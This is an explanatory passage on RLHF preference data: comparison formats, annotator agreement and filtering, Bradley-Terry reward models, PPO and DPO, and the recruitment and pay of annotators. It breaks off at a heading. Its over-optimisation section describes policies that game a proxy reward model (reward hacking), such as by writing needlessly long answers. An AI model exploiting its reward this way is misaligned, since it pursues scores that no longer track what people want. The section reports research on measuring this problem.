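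Other projects designed the task differently. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators write down what they understood from each summary before they saw the original post. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might have missed. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators score each response from 1 to 7 and answer yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They had earlier asked whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because annotators had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text.

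In an early Anthropic interface that Lambert describes, the annotator talked with the model and chose between two replies. When annotators choose at every turn, the conversation normally continues from the reply they picked, so the same person both writes the prompts and judges the responses. Lambert credits John Schulman with the open question of whether one person should do both, since people may favour a response that agrees with what they have just written.

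### Pairs, scales and rankings

Developers ask for comparisons in several formats, which differ in how many ordered pairs they get from one reading of the prompt.

| Format | Example | Ordered pairs from one task |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best of four | Ziegler and colleagues | 3 |
| Compare two, with a nine-point confidence scale | Stiennon and colleagues | 1 |
| Rank four to nine, with ties allowed | Ouyang and colleagues | 6 to 36, minus ties |
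| Compare two on a six-point scale | Wang and colleagues | 1 |
| Compare two, then edit the better one | Llama 3 | 3 |

A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Ranking saves time because the annotator reads the prompt only once, but the pairs are not independent evidence. Suppose that four of nine responses deny that ibuprofen affects lisinopril and five mention the risk. An annotator who believes the denial and ranks those four at the top gets 4 × 5 = 20 pairs wrong because of one mistaken belief.

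For Llama 3, Meta also had annotators edit some of the responses they had chosen. The edited version ranks above the chosen response, which ranks above the rejected one. Lambert points out that in an ordinary comparison, the winner only has to be better than the alternative. Both responses may be wrong, but editing can add a correct one if the annotator can find the errors.

Comparisons became popular partly because people are poor at giving absolute scores. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that annotators asked for a number struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. Many projects now ask how much better the preferred response is, some on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and others on an eight-point scale with no tie. Developers often discard this extra detail before training. In its early work, Anthropic collected preferences on an eight-point scale but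 kept only which response won. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged annotators to mark similar responses as tied, then left the ties out of reward-model training.

When developers keep the strength of a preference, it may partly reflect which company organised the annotation. In HelpSteer3, scores from Scale AI's annotators cluster around −2 and 2, which mean that one response is clearly better, while scores from Translated's annotators cluster around zero after averaging. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give firmer judgements. But Translated handled all the non-English prompts, which were older and perhaps easier, so the two models' responses may have been closer in quality.

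### How filtering raises the agreement figure

After annotation, Wang and colleagues removed any pair that even one annotator had marked as "neither response is valid". For each remaining pair, they kept the three scores closest to one another, and removed the pair if those three differed by more than two points. Otherwise they averaged the three scores and rounded the result to a whole number. Pairs whose final score was zero stayed in the published dataset, but the researchers did not train reward models on them.

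Suppose five annotators give scores of −3, 1, 2, 2 and 2. The researchers keep the three 2s, and the pair enters the dataset as a clear win for Response 2. Dropping the −3 is sensible if that annotator confused the two responses. But if that annotator was the only one who spotted a dangerous error in Response 2, the filter has removed the only correct label.

The researchers then measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. With the weights they used, it can be written as

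κ = 1 − (average squared gap between two annotators' scores) / (average squared gap if scores were paired at random)

Squaring makes large disagreements count much more than small ones. Ratings of 1 and 2 count as a disagreement of 1, while ratings of −3 and 3 count as 36. Kappa was 0.89 for the whole dataset, ranging from 0.857 for non-English prompts to 0.897 for code.

These figures cover only the labels that survived the filter, which removes the large gaps between annotators' scores that would lower kappa most. The filter allows gaps of at most two points, and because the scale has no zero, −1 and 1 are two points apart. Two surviving scores can therefore favour different responses only if both annotators thought the difference was slight.

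A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. If three annotators ignore the responses and each choose one of the six scores by rolling a die, their kappa is zero. Suppose that only the pairs on which their scores span two points or less are kept, which happens for 60 of the 216 possible rolls. Among those 60, the average squared gap between two annotators' scores is about 1.47, compared with 8.6 if the surviving scores were paired at random. The filter therefore raises kappa from zero to 1 − 1.47/8.6, or about 0.83.

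Nvidia's kappa of 0.89 is weak evidence of how well its annotators initially agreed, because it was calculated on filtered labels. Kappa on the unfiltered labels, or the share of pairs removed for disagreement, would be a better guide. Wang and colleagues list the filter, along with strict recruitment and quality control, as a reason for the high figure. The annotators were still not choosing at random, and training on their labels produced useful models.

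Stiennon and colleagues found that their attempts to filter comparisons generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels that annotators gave with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing annotators who agreed less often with the others did not help.

### Agreement rates and what they leave out

Earlier projects reported simpler agreement rates, the share of comparisons on which two people made the same choice. The raw percentages are not directly comparable, because two people choosing at random agree 25% of the time when picking the best of four responses and 50% of the time when picking the better of two. The last column of the table below adjusts for this with the formula (agreement − chance)/(1 − chance), which gives the agreement above chance as a share of the maximum possible.

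| Project | Who agreed | Chance | Agreement | Adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, cheerful stories | Researchers with annotators | 25% | 38% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Researchers with annotators | 25% | 46% | 0.28 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, both tasks | Researchers with each other | 25% | about 60% | 0.47 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with annotators | 50% | about 73% | 0.46 |
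| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 50% | about 73% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, screened | Annotators with each other | 50% | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, unscreened | Annotators with each other | 50% | 77.3% | 0.55 |

The adjustment treats the InstructGPT figures as agreement on pairs, which seems right because Ouyang and colleagues compare them with the 73% from the summarisation project. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent, which probably raised their figures a little.

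After the adjustment, researchers agreed with one another about equally often in the two summarisation projects. Annotators agreed with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with one another in the earlier project, but about as often in the later one. This fits the explanation in Stiennon and colleagues' paper that closer contact with annotators improved agreement, although the models and the responses had also changed.

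Agreement also depends on how different the responses are. Stiennon and colleagues found agreement of about 65% when the least proficient annotators compared two summaries from the same model, and about 85% when the most proficient annotators compared a model's summary with one written by the person who had posted the story. A developer could therefore raise the agreement rate by choosing more unequal pairs, even though a good model may learn most from close pairs.

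When the researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%, so some of their disagreements must have come from something one person had missed or weighed differently rather than from fixed differences in taste. But people also defer to confident colleagues, so the higher agreement doesn't prove that discussion led them to the better summary.

In the InstructGPT project, annotators who had passed a screening test agreed with one another less than those who had taken no test. A developer who used agreement to measure quality would therefore have preferred the unscreened group. The test measured sensitivity to harmful content and agreement with the researchers, and people who notice more potential problems in a response may have more to disagree about. The two groups may also have judged different material.

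The basic difficulty is that two people can agree on the wrong response. Suppose each annotator independently picks the better response with probability a. Two annotators then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement rate of 73% is consistent with annotators who are each independently right 84% of the time, but also with annotators who are each right only 63% of the time. Suppose that all the annotators share a misconception that makes them choose the wrong response on 20% of the pairs, and that each is independently right on 78.5% of the rest. They agree on every pair in the first set and on about 66% of the others, which makes 73% overall.

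As with demonstrations, a majority vote helps only with the independent mistakes. To tell the two groups apart, a developer needs some comparisons whose correct answers are known from another source, such as the drug label in the lisinopril example.

### When instructions decide the label

An annotator who understands the subject may still have to choose between a more useful response and a more accurate one. The developer's instructions then determine the label. InstructGPT's instructions prioritized helpfulness for training data but truthfulness and harmlessness for evaluation, so an annotator could follow them correctly both times and give the same pair opposite labels.

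As an exception, the evaluation instructions let annotators prefer the more helpful response if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as therapy, loan applications, or medical or legal advice. For example, an annotator could prefer a lively film festival guide with one wrong date to a dull but accurate one. The exception does not cover Answer A on lisinopril, because its error is serious and the question is medical. But an annotator has to know that the statement in Answer A is false before applying any of these rules.

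Ouyang and colleagues said they really cared about truthfulness and harmlessness, but they did not prioritize them in training because they would have had to decide when the model should refuse a request. That decision depends on the application, and a model that learns to refuse may also refuse harmless requests.

Other developers ranked the criteria differently. Stiennon and colleagues gave annotators a list of criteria in descending order of weight, with clarity above accuracy. Wang and colleagues put overall helpfulness first and correctness second. Within correctness, they listed following the user's instructions before factual accuracy, and they told annotators to consider how much errors matter, not just how many there are. In their example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football championship. One response correctly names Spain but gives the wrong date and city for the final. The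 other gets the date and city right but names England. Annotators should prefer the first response, although it has more errors, because the user asked about the winner.

Annotators can disagree even when they find the instructions clear. All 19 InstructGPT annotators who answered a voluntary survey said the instructions made their task clear, yet the group that produced the training data disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. The researchers also revised the instructions during the project, so earlier and later labels did not always follow the same rules.

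Annotators' standards can shift even when the instructions stay the same. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues had annotators in most batches compare summaries from an unchanged model with summaries written by people. Each side's share of wins stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the annotators' standards had not shifted much.

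## How comparisons become a reward model

A reward model has to use annotators' choices to score any response, including responses no annotator has read. Developers train it with a formula that uses two responses' scores to predict how people will choose between them.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, another chapter of his textbook, starts from two items that each have a positive strength. The chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as exp(r), where the score r can be any number, gives

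P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) leaves only the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives 0.5, and large differences give probabilities close to 0 or 1.

Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice, it minimises minus the logarithm of that probability, averaged over all comparisons:

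loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose a reward model in the lisinopril example scores Answer B, which sends the user to a pharmacist, at 1.2 and Answer A, which wrongly says that the drugs don't interact, at 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts a 73% probability that an annotator will prefer B. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chooses B and 1.31 if the annotator chooses A.

| Score of B minus score of A | Predicted chance of choosing B | Loss if the annotator chose B | Loss if the annotator chose A |
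|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Each label pushes the scores with a strength equal to the slope of the loss, which is the probability the reward model gave to the option the annotator rejected. When B's score is 1 higher than A's, a vote for B pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.27, and a vote for A pushes them together with a strength of 0.73. One mistaken vote for A therefore cancels almost three correct votes for B. The pushes balance when 73% of votes go to B.

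### What a score means

If a share q of annotators prefers one response, the loss is lowest when the two scores differ by log(q/(1 − q)). This difference reflects how consistently annotators choose a response, not how much the choice matters. If 73% of annotators prefer the safer advice about painkillers and 73% prefer one of two titles for a poem, the loss is lowest at a difference of about 1 in both cases.

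Only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful, because adding 5 to every score doesn't change its predictions of which response annotators will prefer. Annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so a developer could add a different constant for each prompt without changing those predictions either. Therefore, if a poem scores 2 and an answer to a question about a drug scores 1, the poem isn't necessarily the better response.

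Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores so that the annotators' demonstrations averaged 0. A positive score then means that the reward model rates a response above the average demonstration. The shift is a convenience, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change the best policy for reinforcement learning with the drift penalty described below.

The formula also rests on assumptions about people. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to it. Each response has a single true value. Each annotator misjudges that value by some personal amount, then picks the response that seems better. The difference between an annotator's two misjudgements follows a logistic distribution centred on zero and is independent across comparisons.

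A centre of zero means that annotators' misjudgements favour neither response on average. But if many annotators believe that a painkiller can't affect a blood-pressure drug, their misjudgements will favour Answer A. The labels don't distinguish this bias from a real difference in quality, so the reward model's scores include it.

In *Lecture 8*, a 2026 lecture from his course on post-training, Lambert objects more broadly to representing preferences with a single number. Economists have shown that this is possible if a person's preferences follow certain rules, but he argues that annotators' preferences break nearly all of those rules. Preferences change over time and with the framing of the question. They can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. The reward model combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length into one score,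 and the policy is then trained against it.

Sun and colleagues worry less about the exact form of the model, arguing that a reward model mainly has to put responses in the right order. Other assumptions about annotators' errors give slightly different curves. Their argument makes the Bradley-Terry formula easier to defend, but the reward model still depends on annotators to get the order right.

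### Training on rankings

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. The original layer produces a probability for every possible next token, and the new one produces a single number after the model has processed the prompt and the whole response. Ouyang and colleagues started from a model they had already fine-tuned on demonstrations. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even when training the 175-billion-parameter policy, because training a larger reward model could be unstable.

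A response in a training set often appears in only one comparison, so the reward model must predict its score from features of the text, using what annotators chose in other comparisons. Answer A might score well because annotators liked other short, reassuring responses, even if nobody had ever compared answers about lisinopril. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. Users there made more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. Each model appeared in over 26,000 of them on average, so its score could come directly from its own results.

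Rankings provide several comparisons of each response, but this repetition also makes the responses easy for the reward model to memorise. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning it learned peculiarities of the training responses that didn't help it judge new ones.

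They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one ranking together in the same training step. The reward model then processes each response once, instead of once for each pair it appears in. The loss is averaged over the pairs, so a ranking of nine responses counts no more than a ranking of four. If an annotator's mistaken belief reverses 20 of the 36 pairs in a ranking, the errors still affect only one training item. With this change, the model predicted new comparisons much more accurately.

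### How accurate the InstructGPT reward model was

To measure accuracy, Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups. They trained reward models on comparisons from four groups and tested them on the fifth, rotating through the groups. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators they had been trained on and 69.6% of those made by held-out annotators. Guessing would give 50%. The small drop suggests that the models mostly learned preferences the annotators shared.

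Even a perfect predictor would score below 100%, because the annotators agreed with each other on only 72.6% of comparisons. If they had split 84 to 16 on every pair, they would have agreed at about that rate, and always predicting the majority's choice would be right 84% of the time. They would also have agreed at about that rate if they had been unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, but the best possible accuracy would then be only 73%. The ceiling is therefore between 73% and 84%, and the reward model was anywhere from very close to it to about 11 points below.

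Like agreement rates, these figures don't measure how often the preferred response was correct. Lambert calls this kind of accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because developers want a good policy, and predicting annotators' choices is only a step towards one.

### Training the policy against the score

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), with a deduction from the reward model's score:

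reward = r(response) − β × log(p(response) / p₀(response))

Here p is the response's probability under the policy, p₀ is its probability under the SFT model, and β sets the size of the penalty. If a response is ten times as likely under the policy as under the SFT model, the penalty is 2.3β. The average of the logarithm over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the SFT model.

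The penalty keeps the policy close to the kinds of responses on which the reward model is accurate. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), it also preserves variety, because without it the policy can collapse into giving a single high-scoring response. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made their models worse at some standard tests of reading and translation. They greatly reduced this decline by mixing in more training on ordinary pretraining text.

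For a given reward model and β, the best policy has a simple form:

p(response) is proportional to p₀(response) × exp(r(response)/β)

Suppose the SFT model gives each of the two lisinopril answers half the time, and B's score is 1 higher than A's. With β = 1, the best policy gives Answer B 73% of the time, the same as the share of annotators who would choose it. The best policy gives Answer B 88% of the time with β = 0.5 and 98% of the time with β = 0.25.

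Supervised fine-tuning pulls a model towards giving each answer as often as the demonstrators did, while reinforcement learning with a small penalty turns a moderate majority into near-certainty. Rafailov and colleagues see an advantage in selecting among a model's behaviours, because a model should know about a misconception that half of people hold but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers. The benefit depends on which answer the majority prefers. If 73% of annotators preferred Answer A, the same settings would make the policy give the false reassurance 98% of the time.

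### Over-optimisation

As the policy trains, its responses become less like those that annotators compared and more like those that the reward model scores too highly. Beyond some point, the responses' scores keep rising while their quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

Measuring overoptimisation with people would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model instead. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and used them to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels and optimised policies against the proxies. Because the gold model could score every response, they could see how the proxy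 and gold scores diverged.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

The constants α and β come from fitting the curves, and this β is unrelated to the drift penalty. In both formulas, the gold score first rises and later falls. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and drops to 0.8 when d reaches 4. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000 and found that it still held when they tested it up to 60,000.

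One of the two main explanations Gao and colleagues offer for the gap between the scores is random noise in the proxy. A response can score highly because it is good or because the proxy happens to overrate it, and picking the highest scores selects for both. If the noise is normally distributed and varies as much as true quality does, only half of any gain in the proxy's score is real. But such noise would only slow improvement, so it can't explain why quality falls.

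The researchers attribute the fall mainly to the proxy learning rules that fail outside its training data. If longer responses were always better among those compared, the proxy may learn to reward length, and the policy will keep writing longer responses after the extra length stops helping. They had seen InstructGPT-style policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

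Larger proxies lost less quality for the same amount of drift. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many new comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference. Larger policies started with a higher gold score, but they peaked after almost the same amount of drift and exploited the proxy about as much as smaller ones.

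The drift penalty worked like stopping training early: it limited how far the policy moved, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds generally, the penalty can keep a policy away from a reward model's worst mistakes but can't correct them. That takes new comparisons of the policy's latest responses, which is one reason developers collect on-policy data in batches. The researchers calculate that each extra round should raise the peak gold score if the fitted constants stay the same from round to round, an assumption they didn't test.

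Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. When K is small, the policy can't move far enough to use everything the comparisons contain. Once K passes roughly log M, the comparisons can't guide any further movement, and the risk of over-optimisation grows.

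They tested the formula on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For their smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation, a plain logarithm 99.0%, and a straight line only 57%. The exact formula is therefore uncertain, but the returns clearly diminish. Over this range, multiplying the number of comparisons by 500 increases √(log M) by only about 40%. The same slow growth appeared when they drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed about a third of the labels.

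Neither project used human labels, and Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy. The larger limitation is that the gold model is right by definition. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment doesn't cover a second gap, between what annotators choose and what people really want. If annotators reliably prefer Answer A, a larger reward model, more comparisons and a well-chosen penalty will all help the policy give Answer A.

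### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy in the previous part and solves it for the score:

r(response) = β × log(p(response) / p₀(response)) + a constant that depends only on the prompt

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the constant disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

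loss = −log σ(β × log(p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)) − β × log(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)))

Everything in this formula is a probability from the policy or from the fixed SFT model. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. The ratio between them is then four times what it was, so the predicted preference for the chosen response rises to 67% and the loss falls to 0.41.

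Each DPO step raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's. The step is larger when the policy still ranks the rejected response higher, and when Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's text could degenerate. In their tests on summaries, dialogue and sentiment control, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. It is also simpler, because the policy doesn't need to generate new responses during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes its training as more stable.

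DPO removes a stage of training but still depends on annotators, because it uses the same labels and the same assumption about how people choose. It can also over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes on comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods. GPT-4 judged the results. Quality rose and then fell as the models drifted, much as Gao and colleagues had found. When the penalty on drift was weak, models often peaked after only a quarter of the data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, deteriorated soonest.

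The loss suggests why. In the example above, it would fall to the same 0.41 if the chosen response became half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, because the ratio between them would be the same. The lost probability would go to other responses, which annotators may never have compared. Falling probabilities aren't always harmful, and in these experiments quality at first improved as the chosen responses became less likely. But among models of the same size, how well a model ranked the comparisons was almost unrelated to the quality of what it wrote. GPT-4's verdicts measure quality imperfectly, so the exact turning points are less certain than the overall pattern.

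### Demonstrations and comparisons side by side

In the InstructGPT evaluations, annotators liked the original GPT-3 least. They liked GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt better, models trained on demonstrations better still, and models that had also gone through reinforcement learning based on comparisons best. At the largest size, they preferred the final InstructGPT model to the model trained only on demonstrations about 73% of the time.

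This result applies to models from 2022. The final models were trained on both kinds of data, so their lead shows only what comparisons added to a model already trained on demonstrations. It doesn't show that a comparison is more useful than a demonstration, and the two also serve different purposes.

| | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| What one item tells the model | Every word of one acceptable response | Which of two responses an annotator preferred |
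| What it can add | Content the model would hardly ever write by itself | A change in how often the model writes things it already can |
| What limits the result | What annotators can write | What annotators can recognise among the model's responses |
| What the annotator must do | Recall the facts and compose a response | Notice the differences that matter, including false statements |
| What an annotator who doesn't know may leave behind | A skipped prompt or a thin, vague response | A label that looks like any other |

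A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, while a demonstration specifies dozens or hundreds of words. The extra detail matters when the model's own responses consistently omit something. If the model never mentions kidneys when asked about ibuprofen and lisinopril, annotators can't choose a response that does, so a pharmacist has to write one. A comparison can still be useful when both responses are wrong, because it can move the model towards the less harmful one.

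Where people can recognise better answers than they could write, comparisons can train a policy to surpass anything its annotators would have written. Lambert considers this one of the main reasons that preference data works. The advantage mostly disappears for the lisinopril question, because an annotator needs the same fact to reject Answer A as to write Answer B.

The two tasks also differ in how easily a developer can detect an annotator's ignorance. An annotator who is asked to write about the interaction but doesn't understand it may skip the prompt or produce two vague sentences, and a reviewer can see that something is missing. Some will write a confident falsehood instead, but a pharmacist can still find it in the text. An annotator asked to choose between A and B can always click on one of them. A guess has a 50% chance of being right, and a choice based on a shared misconception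 may have almost none. Unless the developer also asks for a reason, both look the same in the dataset as a pharmacist's judgement.

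## How annotators are recruited, paid and checked

If a developer can't tell from a label whether the annotator knew the subject, it has to control quality through its choice of annotators and their working conditions. Large developers leave much of this work to outside vendors.

### From developer to worker

Google sets the rules for rating answers from its Gemini models, but the raters work for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*. Scale AI recruits through websites called Outlier and Remotasks. Outlier's general manager told Fast Company Middle East that the company had paid tens of thousands of freelancers hundreds of millions of dollars in about a year. Mercor places tens of thousands of professionals in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg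 Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026).

Annotators usually learn little about the developer whose model they help train. In a feature on data workers that Longreads credits to Josh Dzieza of *The Verge*, managers call the developer only "the client". Workers who discover its name aren't allowed to tell even their colleagues. Annotators therefore can't ask the developer what counts as a helpful answer, or whether medical answers should be written for patients or doctors, unless someone at the vendor passes the question on.

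Developers have a commercial reason for this secrecy, because one vendor often works for several competitors. In June 2025 Meta invested billions of dollars in Scale AI and hired its founder. Days later OpenAI was winding down its work with Scale, according to *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025). But Scale had left its clients' instructions in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open, including at least seven confidential manuals for Google projects, according to a Business Insider investigation described in TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*.

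### How developers and vendors choose annotators

OpenAI found the InstructGPT contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. Ouyang and colleagues then tested the candidates in four ways:

- Candidates flagged sensitive text, such as toxic, sexual or political passages, and the researchers measured how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels.
- Candidates ranked several model responses to the same prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
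- Candidates answered a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance, and the researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7.
- Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

The researchers aimed for about 75% agreement on the first two tests and a score of 6 on the third, but used their own judgement for the final choice. None of the tests measured knowledge of a field such as medicine or law. Of the 19 contractors who answered the project's survey, seven had a master's degree and none had a doctorate.

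That was a reasonable way to staff a project in which almost half the customer prompts asked for stories and other new text. But it is weaker for factual questions, because this kind of ranking test rewards candidates who agree with the researchers. If the researchers had believed Answer A about lisinopril and ibuprofen, a pharmacist who preferred Answer B would have lost marks.

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HREF*, used a simpler screen to recruit annotators for a project that tested automatic judges of model responses. They invited native English speakers from the United States, Britain and Canada who had at least a bachelor's degree and an approval rate above 99% for earlier work on Prolific, a site that supplies research participants. Fifty people took a test of ten comparisons, each between two responses that were easy to tell apart. The researchers required at least nine correct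 answers and recruited 16 people.

Someone who chose at random would pass such a test about 1% of the time, and someone who was right on 80% of easy pairs would pass 38% of the time, so the test is good at removing careless people. But an annotator can pass it without knowing anything about kidneys, because easy pairs rarely require specialist knowledge.

Vendors of specialist labour try to test knowledge directly. At Mercor, an AI voice agent interviews each candidate by video for 20 minutes and asks follow-up questions about their field. Contrary Research reports that candidates can retake the interview up to three times and that some roles add a written exercise. Mercor's staff then review the result, according to Fortune (2026). Bianet reports that AI interviewers also record filler words and speaking speed, which are poor evidence of subject knowledge.

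Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants. That figure depends as much on how many unsuitable people apply as on how good those accepted are. Bianet found people on Reddit with doctorates who had failed to get a contract and could see no pattern in who succeeded.

A screening test helps only if the person who passes it also does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a WhatsApp group whose organiser offered "verified" Outlier accounts registered in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. A buyer could work under the name and qualifications of someone who had passed the checks. The report shows that this market exists, but not how much of Outlier's data comes from it.

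### Checks during the work

Ouyang and colleagues trained their contractors and, like the researchers on the earlier summarisation project, answered questions in a shared chat room. In the survey, contractors praised the researchers' helpfulness and communication.

A chat room works well when researchers can talk to 40 people. It is harder to run on a larger project, such as one Dzieza describes in which about 5,000 Mercor workers tagged videos for Meta. When Mercor moved these workers to an identical project at lower pay, it dropped the chat channels for support and help. A communications specialist hired by a vendor to work for a leading AI developer told Bianet that team leads on her project rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or changing guidelines. Some had written "No DMs!" in their profiles. Annotators who can't get answers have to guess what an ambiguous rule means, and their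 guesses will differ.

Hidden test items can catch some errors that instructions don't prevent. A developer mixes unmarked comparisons that have known answers into the ordinary work and tracks how often each annotator gets them right. If one comparison in 20 is a test, an annotator who completes 200 will see ten. Someone who clicks at random will get about five wrong, but a careful annotator who believes that painkillers can't affect blood-pressure drugs may get all ten right if none of them concerns drugs.

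The answer key also has to be correct. If a generalist wrote a key that favours Answer A, the hidden test would penalise the pharmacist and reward everyone who shares the misconception.

Vendors also have people review finished work, and they use the results to decide which annotators to keep. The Scale AI files included lists that classed workers as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating". TechRepublic notes that Scale had banned some of the listed workers by mistake.

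### Pay and time limits

Lyu and colleagues paid annotators $16 an hour. Each judgement took about three minutes, so it cost about 80 cents in wages. Collecting four judgements on each of 1,752 pairs took about 350 hours and cost roughly $5,600 before any fees.

If they had instead paid a flat 80 cents per comparison, an annotator who spent 12 minutes checking the drug labels would have earned $4 an hour, and one who guessed after 30 seconds would have earned $96. Hourly pay removes that incentive to guess, but it can reward slow work, which is one reason vendors set time limits.

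A strict time limit can bring the incentive back. The communications specialist told Bianet that the client sharply cut the time for each task and that she received no pay for tasks that ran over. The number of people on the project also tripled, and her work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours over her last two weeks. Dzieza interviewed a retail expert whose target time for each task dropped from eight hours to five and then to three and a half.

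Mercor tracks working time with monitoring software. Some workers said they switched it off and kept working unpaid because they feared managers would drop them for being slow. If many workers do this, the recorded times will be too short, and managers may conclude that the target is easy to meet.

These accounts come from a small number of mostly anonymous workers, who may have had worse experiences than others. But nearly every worker Dzieza spoke to described the same pattern of rising demands, shorter time limits and falling pay. Scale AI's workers took similar complaints to court. Bianet reports that in April 2026 the company agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims, including that it hadn't paid workers for waiting time and had misclassified them as contractors.

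### The "Bulba Experts" project

Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" programme used supposed authorities in their fields to produce training data for Google. Sam Blum investigated it for *Inc.* magazine in June 2025 (Techmeme, *Internal docs*). Landymore summarises Blum's findings from internal documents and interviews with former contractors in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

The documents covered March 2023 to April 2024. They described contributors who submitted gibberish, false information and "thought processes" written by a chatbot. Former contractors said that many of these contributors were still paid. Clients asked for people with particular degrees, but a former manager who reviewed submissions for Remotasks said that nobody verified the degrees. The manager also recalled that Scale once assigned 800 spammers to the team at once, with too few reviewers to stop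 them. Some people Scale removed came back by disguising their location.

Scale also tried barring contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. This would have excluded competent annotators there without screening out unqualified ones elsewhere.

A Scale spokesperson told *Inc.* that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had clear safeguards to detect and remove spam before customers received anything. This doesn't fully contradict the former workers, who described what contributors submitted, whereas Scale described what it delivered. Neither gave a figure for how much bad work reached Google. Reviewers can easily remove gibberish, but a fluent, false explanation is much harder to catch because a reviewer would often need the degree that the contributor lacked.

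### When annotators use chatbots

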